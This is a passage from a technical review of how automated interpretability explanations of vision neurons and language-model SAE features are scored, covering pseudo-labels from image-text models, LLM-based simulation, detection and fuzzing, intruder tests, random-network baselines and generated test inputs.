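Segmentation models can supply the missing detail. *CLIP-Dissect* describes a 2020 version of Network Dissection that replaces Broden's human annotations with the output of such a model. An evaluator can then use any images, but only concepts that the segmentation model learned from annotated pixels. Oikarinen and Weng suggest open-vocabulary segmentation models, which accept any text, but the number of labels grows quickly. Even the coarse 7-by-7 activation maps in the last block of ResNet-50 would need 49 labels per image. A less demanding option is a detector such as Grounding DINO,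 which draws a box around whatever matches a text. But a box around a heron also contains water, so a neuron that activates on water would partly match the label "heron".

### Accuracy on ImageNet concepts

*Beyond Top Activations* used AUC to measure how well SigLIP detects the ImageNet concept that best matches each of 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50. It compared SigLIP's labels with ImageNet's labels, not with the neurons' activations.

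| AUC of SigLIP's labels | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 1,059 | 52% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 18% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 10% |
| below 0.6 | 217 | 11% |

For about half of the neurons, the pseudo-labels are close to ImageNet's labels. For one in ten, they are hardly better than chance, so a low score is almost no evidence about the quality of the explanation. The table counts each neuron separately, so a concept that SigLIP detects badly is counted many times if it matches many neurons.

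Even an AUC of 0.99 leaves many wrong labels when a concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 images contain the concept, each of those 50 ranks, on average, below about 500 (1%) of the images without it. If an evaluator treats the 50 highest-scoring images as positives, most of those labels could be wrong.

### Accuracy on expert labels

ImageNet's concepts are mostly objects and animals, which people often name in captions. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) also tested attributes. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then choose a class from those predictions alone. Developers of these models have begun to replace expert labels with labels from image-text models.

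The comparison covered three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts such as "red floor". CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses". For CUB, the comparison used 112 of the dataset's bird attributes. In the table, "correct" is the share of a model's positive labels that agree with the reference labels, and "found" is the share of the reference positives that the model marked. Both are averages over concepts.

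| Labels from | Shapes3d, correct / found | CelebA, correct / found | CUB, correct / found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No model was best on all three datasets. The results for Shapes3d are worse than they look, because each picture has exactly one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape. Each picture therefore shows exactly five of the 42 concepts, and random labels would be correct 12% of the time. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, did no better than random labels.

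The rows are not directly comparable. The researchers got yes-or-no labels from CLIP by training a small classifier on its embeddings for each concept, so these figures measure what the embeddings contain, not how well a typed concept name works. Their prompt to LLaVA first named the image's class, so for a bird, LLaVA could have answered from facts about the species rather than from the photograph. They also counted a concept as absent when LLaVA gave no usable answer, which leaves more concepts unlabelled in images that contain them.

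Debole and colleagues then compared concept bottleneck models trained on labels from each source. Each cell shows the F1 score for the class, followed by the AUC for the concepts.

| Training labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| CLIP, similarities used directly | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
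| CLIP, similarities used for training | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Many of the concept scores are below 0.5, which for an ordinary AUC would be worse than guessing. Debole and colleagues do not explain this, so the figures are safer to read as a ranking. The reference labels gave the best concepts on every dataset. These concepts were also the easiest to tell apart, scoring 0.99, 0.74 and 0.75 on the three datasets, on a scale where 1 means each learned concept depends on only one real concept. The best of the other models scored 0.28, 0.39 and 0.60.

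Poor concepts often did not lower class accuracy. On CelebA, where the class is the person's gender, all four models with pseudo-labels were at least as accurate as the one with reference labels. A network can predict gender well from a "necktie" score that does not track neckties, as long as the score carries some information about gender. High class accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's concept labels are right.

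An earlier study, *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024), found the same gap between concept and class accuracy. CLIP's concept accuracy was 24% on CUB's 312 attributes, although a classifier built on the same CLIP scores recognised 76% of the birds. On AwA2, which has 85 animal attributes, concept accuracy was 49% and class accuracy 90%. On RIVAL, which has 18 easier attributes, the figures were 59% and 96%. A labeller that always answered "absent" would get more than 24% of CUB's yes-or-no labels right, so the concept accuracies must measure something else. They are useful mainly for comparing datasets within the study.

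### Which concepts fail

CLIP is clearly weak at identifying the colours of parts. Selvaraj and colleagues found that it tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a red bird with black wings may also get a high score for "red wing". The same mistake could explain part of the failure on Shapes3d, where a model has to distinguish a red floor from a red wall and a red object. Debole and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the artificial look of the pictures, since the colours themselves must be familiar. Both explanations could be true, and testing on photographs of coloured rooms would help to separate them.

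Some concept names are too vague for any labeller. Shapes3d's sizes include "slightly big object" and "very big object", which nobody could tell apart without seeing the other pictures. CelebA's list includes "attractive". Low agreement on such concepts is due more to the vague name than to the model.

Medical signs are hard to label accurately even with a specialised model. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology, on attributes of white blood cells and measured an accuracy of 43%. Training a small extra layer on the image encoder's output, with expert labels for only some of the images, raised accuracy to 64%. A network trained in the usual way reached 66%. The image encoder had evidently captured much of the relevant detail, but comparing its output with the attribute's name did not recover it. On CUB, the same training raised concept accuracy from 24% to 64%.

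There is less evidence on textures. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that CLIP can identify colours and other simple patterns but sometimes suggests a concept that is too complex for the neuron. An image encoder trained with captions may well favour "zebra" over "stripes", since people tend to name the animal in captions.

In Debole and colleagues' test on CelebA, "no beard" was among the concepts that the CLIP-based models mixed up most with others, which is one hint that such models handle negation poorly. An evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the label for "beard" from 1, as *Beyond Top Activations* does for explanations that contain "not". It multiplies the labels $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two concepts joined by "and", and uses $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ for "or". These rules treat the concepts as independent. If "dog" and "pet" both have a label of 0.5 because the same animal is hard to identify,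 "dog and pet" gets 0.25, which is too low. The rules also cannot express a count such as "three dogs", and neither Debole and colleagues nor Selvaraj and colleagues report results for counts.

### What newer models change

Newer image-text models have brought small gains on ImageNet concepts. When *Beyond Top Activations* used a model's labels to choose which images to send to human raters, replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, reduced the error of the final scores by about 2%, while using the older CLIP instead raised it by about 5%. Most of these concepts were already easy to label, so the test gives little evidence of how much newer models help with parts, colours or medical signs.

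Multimodal language models could make a bigger difference, because they answer questions about the image. An evaluator can ask whether the floor is red, or explain in the question what "slightly big" means. The LLaVA version that Debole and colleagues tested was small and far less capable than current models, so its results probably understate what these models can now do.

The main obstacle to labelling with multimodal models is the computation required. CLIP encodes each image and each concept once, but a multimodal model has to run once for every image-concept pair. Labelling the 25,000 CelebA training images with 39 concepts takes 975,000 runs, compared with about 25,000 encodings for CLIP. Debole and colleagues left out larger models, which developers of concept bottleneck models rarely use because of this computation.

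### The circularity argument

If an image-text model helps to choose an explanation and then helps to score it, the score may be too high. The argument has three premises:

- The explanation method chose the explanation because a model's labels for it fitted the neuron's activations.
- Part of that fit came from errors in the labels.
- The model that labels the images for scoring makes the same errors.

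Suppose a neuron activates only on the 100 snowy scenes in a set of 10,000 photographs, and the only huskies in the set appear in ten of those scenes. The list of candidate explanations has no word for snow, and the labeller marks all the snowy scenes, and only those scenes, as "husky". The method then chooses "husky", with a correlation of 1. With correct labels, the correlation would be 0.31.

Scoring on held-out images does not help here, because the labeller will mark new snowy scenes as "husky" too. It removes only the part of the fit that came from chance, such as a few wrong labels that happened to coincide with strong activations. Linear Explanations needs held-out images for that purpose because it searches thousands of concepts and also fits weights.

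Using a different labelling model for scoring keeps errors from recurring only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the models should differ because an explanation based on a shared error could still score well. In their main experiment, however, both were SigLIP models of different sizes, so they repeated the scoring with a CLIP model. The table gives the average correlations for ResNet-50.

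| Explanations from | Scored with SigLIP | Scored with CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | −19% |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | −14% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | −8% |
| Linear Explanations, ImageNet labels | 0.292 | 0.255 | −13% |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.377 | 0.296 | −22% |

All scores fell, probably because CLIP is the weaker labeller. The SigLIP version of Linear Explanations lost the most, and CLIP-Dissect, which had used CLIP, lost the least. Circularity would produce this pattern, but Network Dissection used neither model and lost almost as much as the SigLIP version. The SigLIP version's lead over the version with ImageNet labels shrank from 0.085 to 0.042, and from 0.098 to 0.033 on a network trained on Places365. So more than half of the lead may have depended on using related models for both steps.

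The remaining lead could still be partly circular, since CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captioned images and may share some errors. Another possible reason for the lead is that the SigLIP version could choose from 8,438 concepts, far more than ImageNet's labels provide. When Oikarinen and Weng limited it to the 1,000 ImageNet class names and scored it with SigLIP again, its correlation fell from 0.377 to 0.338, so the larger vocabulary accounts for a little under half of the original lead. ImageNet's single label per photograph may also have lowered the other version's score.

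Human raters offer a stricter test because their mistakes are less likely to match SigLIP's. When *Beyond Top Activations* used only crowd workers' labels, the SigLIP version's single-concept explanations scored higher than CLIP-Dissect's on ResNet-50 (0.126 against 0.102), but the difference could have been due to chance, as it was on the vision transformer.

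## Pseudo-labels from language models

For text, evaluators can use a language model instead of crowd workers. The model reads an explanation and a passage, then predicts whether or where the unit activates. It can apply explanations that are hard to reduce to a single embedding, such as "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", though it makes mistakes. Evaluators have asked models to label every token, whole passages, or tokens marked in advance.

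### Simulation

In OpenAI's 2023 method, called simulation, a language model labels every token. The prompt begins with general instructions, which state that each neuron responds to a particular thing in a short document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most are 0. A few worked examples follow, each with an explanation and a text in which every token has its activation beside it. The prompt then gives the explanation under test and a new text.

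The evaluator can ask about one token at a time, but that takes a separate prompt for each token. OpenAI's cheaper version lists all the tokens at once, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. At each of those positions, the evaluator reads off the probability $P_i(v)$ that the model gave to each number $v$ from 0 to 10, rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, and takes the average:

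$$\hat a_i=\sum_{v=0}^{10} v\,P_i(v)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the value 0, 0.1 to the value 8 and 0.8 to the value 9, the prediction for that token is 8.0. The predictions form a concept vector with one graded entry per token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, so dividing the predictions by 10 to put them on the usual scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't change it.

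### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that SAE features don't need graded labels. A feature is zero on nearly every token, so predicting only whether it is active should capture most of its variation. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier and test it with two easier tasks.

In detection, the prompt contains the explanation and five short passages in random order, and the model returns a list of five ones and zeros. The concept vector has one yes-or-no entry per passage. The model doesn't have to find the activating token, so an explanation can score well even if it only describes the right kind of text.

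In fuzzing, the evaluator puts markers around some tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. Each label applies to a passage with its markers, so the same passage can be correct with one set of markers and incorrect with another. The evaluator then checks the answers against the tokens that activated the feature.

The worked examples in the detection and fuzzing prompts are not entirely consistent. For the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the sample answer in the detection prompt rejects a passage about a defensive end but accepts one about a tackle and a guard, although none of these is a tight end. The fuzzing example accepts "running backs" and the "end" in "defensive end". The examples therefore leave it unclear how strictly a labeller should read an explanation.

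### One passage labelled three ways

EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Take the passage "They won't stop calling, so we stop answering", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. A labeller that applies each explanation correctly might give these simulated activations:

| | They | won't | stop | calling | so | we | stop | answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
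| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.65 for the first explanation, which is too broad, and 1 for the second. In detection, both explanations lead to the correct label for the passage, 1, so the broad one scores as well as the second.

For fuzzing, suppose the evaluator first marks the "stop" that activated the feature. Both explanations again lead to the right answer. The evaluator then makes an incorrect version by marking one of the seven inactive tokens at random. The broad explanation leads to a mistake only if the mark falls on the second "stop", a one-in-seven chance.

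An explanation that is too narrow, such as "'stop' after 'don't'", fails all three tests. The labeller rejects the passage in detection, rejects the correct mark in fuzzing, and predicts 0 for every token in simulation.

Simulation detected that the explanation was too broad here because the passage contains a second "stop". Most passages don't, so a labeller could mark "stop" wherever it occurs and still get a high correlation on passages that activate the feature. This is why EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall too.

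### Cost and sampling

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each, at 2024 prices.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

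The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which companies selling access to the strongest closed models didn't provide. An evaluator without a local model would have had to pay for the more expensive form in the last row.

Detection with Llama costs about 0.6 cents per feature, but only because the sample is small. The researchers recorded activations on 10 million tokens, or about 312,000 passages of 32 tokens. At the same rate, labelling all of these passages would cost about $18 for one explanation and $1.8 million for 100,000 features.

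In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 random passages that didn't activate it. Later studies have used fewer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests a language model designed to have sparse neurons, used ten active and ten silent passages per neuron. That is enough to estimate the average score over 100 neurons, which was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.565 for a dense one, but a single neuron's score near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.08.

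*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared simulation scores on the usual mix of top-activating and random texts with scores on random texts alone. Scores were much lower on random texts alone, though SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

When half the passages activate the feature, detection accuracy equals AUC and so shares AUC's weakness on rare concepts. Suppose the labeller marks 80% of activating passages and 5% of the others as positive. Accuracy is high, at 0.875, but if the feature activates on only one passage in a thousand, fewer than 2% of the passages the labeller would mark as positive activate it. Accuracy is the same whether the explanation is far too broad or the explanation is right and the labeller is wrong on 5% of ordinary text.

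### How much the score depends on the labeller

Paulo and colleagues varied the model that wrote the explanations and the model that supplied the labels. Llama 3.1 70B was the default for both. The table gives median scores, where chance is 0.5 for fuzzing and detection and 0 for simulation.

| Explanation from | Labels from | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
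| Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| a person | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| another feature, at random | Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

A weak labeller lowered the scores by exactly as much as a weak writer. The two rows with Llama 8B also have the same quartiles for fuzzing and detection, which is unlikely to be chance, so one of them may be a copying error. Still, EleutherAI had earlier found that smaller labellers gave lower scores to the same explanations. Different labellers' scores were correlated, and EleutherAI suggests that one could estimate a curve to convert between them. Without such a curve, an evaluator can compare two sets of explanations only if the same model labelled both.

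Simulation seems to gain most from a better labeller. *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) notes on OpenAI's study, reports that larger simulators were better but still fell short of people. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but evaluators don't always use them. For example, the labeller in *Sparse Transformer*, published in October 2026, was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

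Paulo and colleagues also compared the automated scores with human ratings. People saw 700 passages for 81 features and rated each explanation from 1, "not related to the text", to 4, "describes the activation of the tokens". The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for a method that compares embeddings of the explanation and the passage, which needs much less compute. The rating scale has no option for an explanation that is too broad, so these figures are not evidence that fuzzing would catch one.

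The methods don't always agree either. Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but the correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44. This is partly because simulation requires the exact token and detection doesn't. Labelling errors probably contribute too. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38.

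### One model as writer and labeller

Evaluators often use the same model to write an explanation and to label the passages. GPT-4o-mini did both in *Sparse Transformer*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the same arrangement in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One judge model writes the description and then predicts which held-out texts activate the feature.

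As with image-text models, shared errors could raise the score. A model might also interpret its own phrasing more accurately than phrasing from another source. If it uses "formal tone" loosely when writing an explanation, it may apply the phrase just as loosely when labelling, and its labels would then fit the feature better than a human reader's.

The results from Paulo and colleagues show little sign of this bias. When Llama 70B did the labelling, Llama's own explanations scored almost the same as Claude's and a person's, and in simulation the person's did clearly better. But Claude's explanations might really be better than Llama's, with a bias towards Llama's own phrasing hiding the difference. Testing this would also require Claude to label both sets, to see whether the ranking changes. Feldhus and Kopf list the biases of the interpreting models among the questions for future work.

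### Bad explanation or bad label

A poor explanation can score low even if the labeller makes no mistakes. One feature in the study by Paulo and colleagues activates on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation based only on the strongest activations described "the concept of a buffer" and scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. An explanation based on the whole activation range included the other words and scored 0.95 and 0.93. Both were scored with the same labeller, which was presumably correct to reject "Buffy" under the first explanation.

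Other explanations are too vague to apply. One describes "verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a note that the tone is often formal or descriptive. It scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, which is below chance. When the evaluator marked "is needed" in a sentence, the labeller accepted the words as a match. Without the marks, it rejected that sentence and accepted others in which the feature was inactive. Nearly every English sentence has a verb that fits the description, so a careful person would probably have done no better.

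Some errors clearly come from the labeller rather than the explanation. In EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing, the labeller "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples", even though the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens. Most explanations rule out a random token, so better explanations would hardly have helped. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. A labeller that accepted every mark would be right on the 50 of 70 passages that were marked correctly in that version. It would score only 0.5 on the measure EleutherAI reported, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correctly and incorrectly marked passages.

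An evaluator can investigate a low score by giving the same passages and explanation to a stronger model or to several people. If their labels predict the feature much better, the first labeller's mistakes caused the low score. If they agree with one another but still mispredict the feature, the explanation is wrong. If they disagree, the explanation is probably too vague. Relabelling costs more than one automated score, but a sample of features is enough to estimate how often each problem occurs.

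Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than a good description. Random explanations score at chance, so skill alone isn't enough to produce a high score. But a capable labeller could guess what a vague explanation was meant to cover, which would give the explanation a higher score than a human reader's understanding of it would justify.

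More exact wording would reduce both problems. Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, which leaves less to interpretation. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) use descriptions of features that are structured but not fully formal. These were as accurate as descriptions in ordinary language, and more concise and consistent. Where a description is a literal pattern, such as "stop" after "won't", a program could supply the labels instead of a language model.

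### Scoring features without explanations

Paulo and Belrose remove the explanation, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did for images. In their main test, intruder detection, the labeller sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range and have their activating tokens marked. The intruder activates other features and has about as many tokens marked, chosen at random. A feature's score is the share of intruders the labeller finds, and guessing would give 20%.

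The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the other passages came from the top of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. On a set of 40 features, the two human labellers' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's correlated with one labeller's at 0.86 and the other's at 0.69.

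People mostly scored higher than the language model on the same features. The task used no explanations, so the difference must come from the labeller. Model size also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, barely more than chance, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.76 for Llama 70B.

A feature with a high intruder score but a low detection score evidently has a recognisable pattern, so the problem is with the explanation or how it was applied. If both scores are low, there may be no pattern to describe. In the study's comparison of methods, however, human intruder scores correlated slightly less with a language model's intruder scores, which don't use explanations (0.75), than with fuzzing scores, which do (0.77). Their correlation with detection scores was only 0.48.

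For large numbers of features, Paulo and Belrose also tried using a small embedding model to test whether activating passages are closer to each other than to other passages. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.42 at first and 0.78 after further training. The training data came from features that had scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection, so the method isn't independent of those two methods.

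Another experiment casts some doubt on yes-or-no labels. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different part of the activation range than the other four. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning each, nobody could find the intruder more often than chance. Llama 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strongly activating passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance, so a simple scale from weak to strong doesn't explain the results either. For many features, a yes-or-no label apparently discards some of what distinguishes weak activations from strong ones.

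### High scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and labelled the passages for 100 features per SAE. The fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks scored lower at the smallest.

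In one control, the study gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so "stop" had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores for this control were close to chance. The labeller was therefore not approving explanations indiscriminately, and most of the labels for the random networks may well have been correct.

Heap and colleagues found a likely reason for the high scores by measuring how many different tokens each feature activates on. Let $p_t$ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy is

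$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that activates on only one token, and 3 for one that activates equally on eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same token, and an SAE can detect this similarity.

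"The word 'stop'" is a correct explanation of a feature that activates on every "stop", so it deserves a high score. But a high average score isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only this about the metrics, and they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

The choice of passages probably hides some of the difference. For a feature that activates on "stop" only after "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would get almost the same detection score as the accurate explanation, because random passages rarely contain the word. Passages with "stop" in other contexts would expose the error. EleutherAI tried to find such passages by taking ones that activate similar features, and Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many explanations don't distinguish between similar features.

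In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They scored 200 features per SAE on 50 activating and 50 random passages, using GPT-4o-mini to write the explanations and label the passages. In one version, they kept each feature's decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

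This is less surprising than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. More importantly, the encoder determines when a feature activates, and the encoder was still free to learn in this version. The decoder affects input-based scores only through its influence on the encoder's training.

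When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues tested a fully random SAE on a trained language model, and its median scores were 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. The labels separate these SAEs from trained ones, although some features with random activation patterns still get a convincing explanation.

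## Inputs generated from a prompt

When a generative model produces the test inputs from the explanation, an evaluator can get positive examples of almost any concept, including ones that no dataset covers. The score is reliable only if the generated inputs show the concept, nothing else in them activates the unit, and the ordinary inputs used for comparison lack the concept.

### How CoSy scores an explanation

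Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, for image models. Suppose the explanation is "coffee mug". The evaluator adds it to a template, such as "realistic photo of a close up of", and a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, generates 50 images from the prompt. The network that contains the neuron then processes these images and a control set, typically 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. If the neuron's output for an image is an activation map, CoSy averages the map to get a single number.

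Let $A_1$ hold the activations on the $m$ generated images and $A_0$ those on the $n$ control images. CoSy reports two scores:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b], \qquad \frac{\mu(A_1)-\mu(A_0)}{\sigma(A_0)}$$

The first score is inverse AUC, except that ties count as 0 instead of 0.5. This matters little for neurons whose activations are rarely equal, but a lot for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs. A feature that activates on 60% of the generated images and 1% of the controls scores about 0.60 by this formula and 0.80 with half credit for ties. The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

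The control set is necessary because many neurons activate on most images, regardless of what the images show. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) tested neurons in a scene classifier on photographs that Google Images returned for each neuron's label. A neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways, activated on 96% of the photographs of central reservations but also on 85% of those without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 85% to 20%.

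Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct explanation of each neuron is its class name. On each classifier, the correct names had an average inverse AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The random names' scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.2, however, so a score of 0.7 for a single neuron is weak evidence that its explanation is right. The scaled MAD separated the two groups more clearly. On ResNet-18 it averaged 6.46 for correct names and −0.11 for random ones, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.79.

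### SAND, MAIA and LINE

Other projects test explanations of vision neurons on generated images. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SAND (2025) measures precision on such images, and MAIA (2024) uses a variant of MAD. MAIA is a multimodal language model with tools for choosing example images, generating new ones and editing them, so it can run its own experiments on a neuron.

*LINE* uses generated images to search for an explanation. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new concept from these names and their scores. SDXL then generates five images of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept based on the three best. For one neuron, the search started from labels such as "pool table"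 and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting".

LINE's score needs no control set, and for a single neuron it would rank explanations in the same order as CoSy's scaled MAD if both used the same images. The control images are the same for every explanation of that neuron, so their mean and standard deviation can't change the order. CoSy's inverse AUC also depends only on how the neuron responds to the generated images, compared with a fixed set of controls. This causes a bias towards explanations that are too specific.

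### Generated text

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and to put each one in a sentence. The share of these sentences that activate the neuron is the explanation's precision. Most of the faulty sentences came from explanations about spelling, because the model has no direct access to the individual letters in its tokens. The researchers therefore checked those explanations with a program.

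Generated sentences can expose errors that OpenAI's mixture of strongly activating and random texts misses. In an example from the paper, a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The random texts will hardly ever contain "2001", so the wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score. When the test sentences are generated from the explanation, half should contain "2001", so precision is 0.5.

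In their sample of 300 neurons, precision and recall gave an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 when they paired explanations with random neurons. The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's scores was −0.1. All 300 explanations had OpenAI scores of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation, but the scores evidently did not help in choosing among them.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) evaluates features of language models with four metrics, one of which, called clarity, uses generated text. A language model writes texts that express the description, and the evaluator compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts:

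$$\text{clarity}=\lvert 2\,s_{\text{inverse AUC}}-1\rvert$$

Because of the absolute value, a feature that is reliably less active on the concept also gets a high score. Ties therefore need half credit. The formula printed by Puri and colleagues gives ties no credit, so a feature that is inactive on every text would have an inverse AUC of 0 and the maximum clarity of 1.

One feature in their study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts about belts don't activate the feature, so its clarity was low. The two metrics that use natural texts were both high, perhaps because a language model may well rate a text containing the expression as a match for "belt". Generation was the stricter test here because the texts were written from the description alone. Boggust and colleagues reused clarity to test their structured descriptions.

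Puri and colleagues chose natural texts as controls because a language model told to avoid a concept may write about it anyway. However, some natural texts will also contain the concept.

### Whether the output shows the concept

Kopf and colleagues used CLIP's image embeddings to compare generated images of 50 ImageNet classes with real photographs of the same classes. SDXL's images had an average similarity of 0.72 when prompted with the close-up template and 0.64 when prompted with "a painting of". A second generator, Stable Cascade, reached 0.69 and 0.64. For scenes from Places365, the plainer template "photo of" worked best, so evaluators need to adapt the prompt to the kind of concept.

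A similarity of 0.72 may be close to the best possible, because real photographs of the same concept also differ. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CLIP similarity of 0.74 among real images of the same concept, across 41 concepts. The similarity between generated and real images was 0.67 to 0.71, depending on the generator. By this coarse measure, generators depict common objects and textures about as well as can be expected.

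Generated inputs work less well for abstract explanations. In the CoSy benchmark, MILAN's explanations had an average inverse AUC of 0.44 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's. Some of MILAN's explanations were "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think its scores were low partly because these are hard to draw. They also argue that an explanation should be understandable, so a low score is still some evidence of poor quality. That is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could be a good explanation with a bad score, because anyone can recognise a white area in a photograph and a neuron in an early layer may respond to exactly that.

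Similarly, LINE warns that specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging may lack good enough generators. An evaluator who can't recognise a disease in a scan can't check whether a generated scan shows it.

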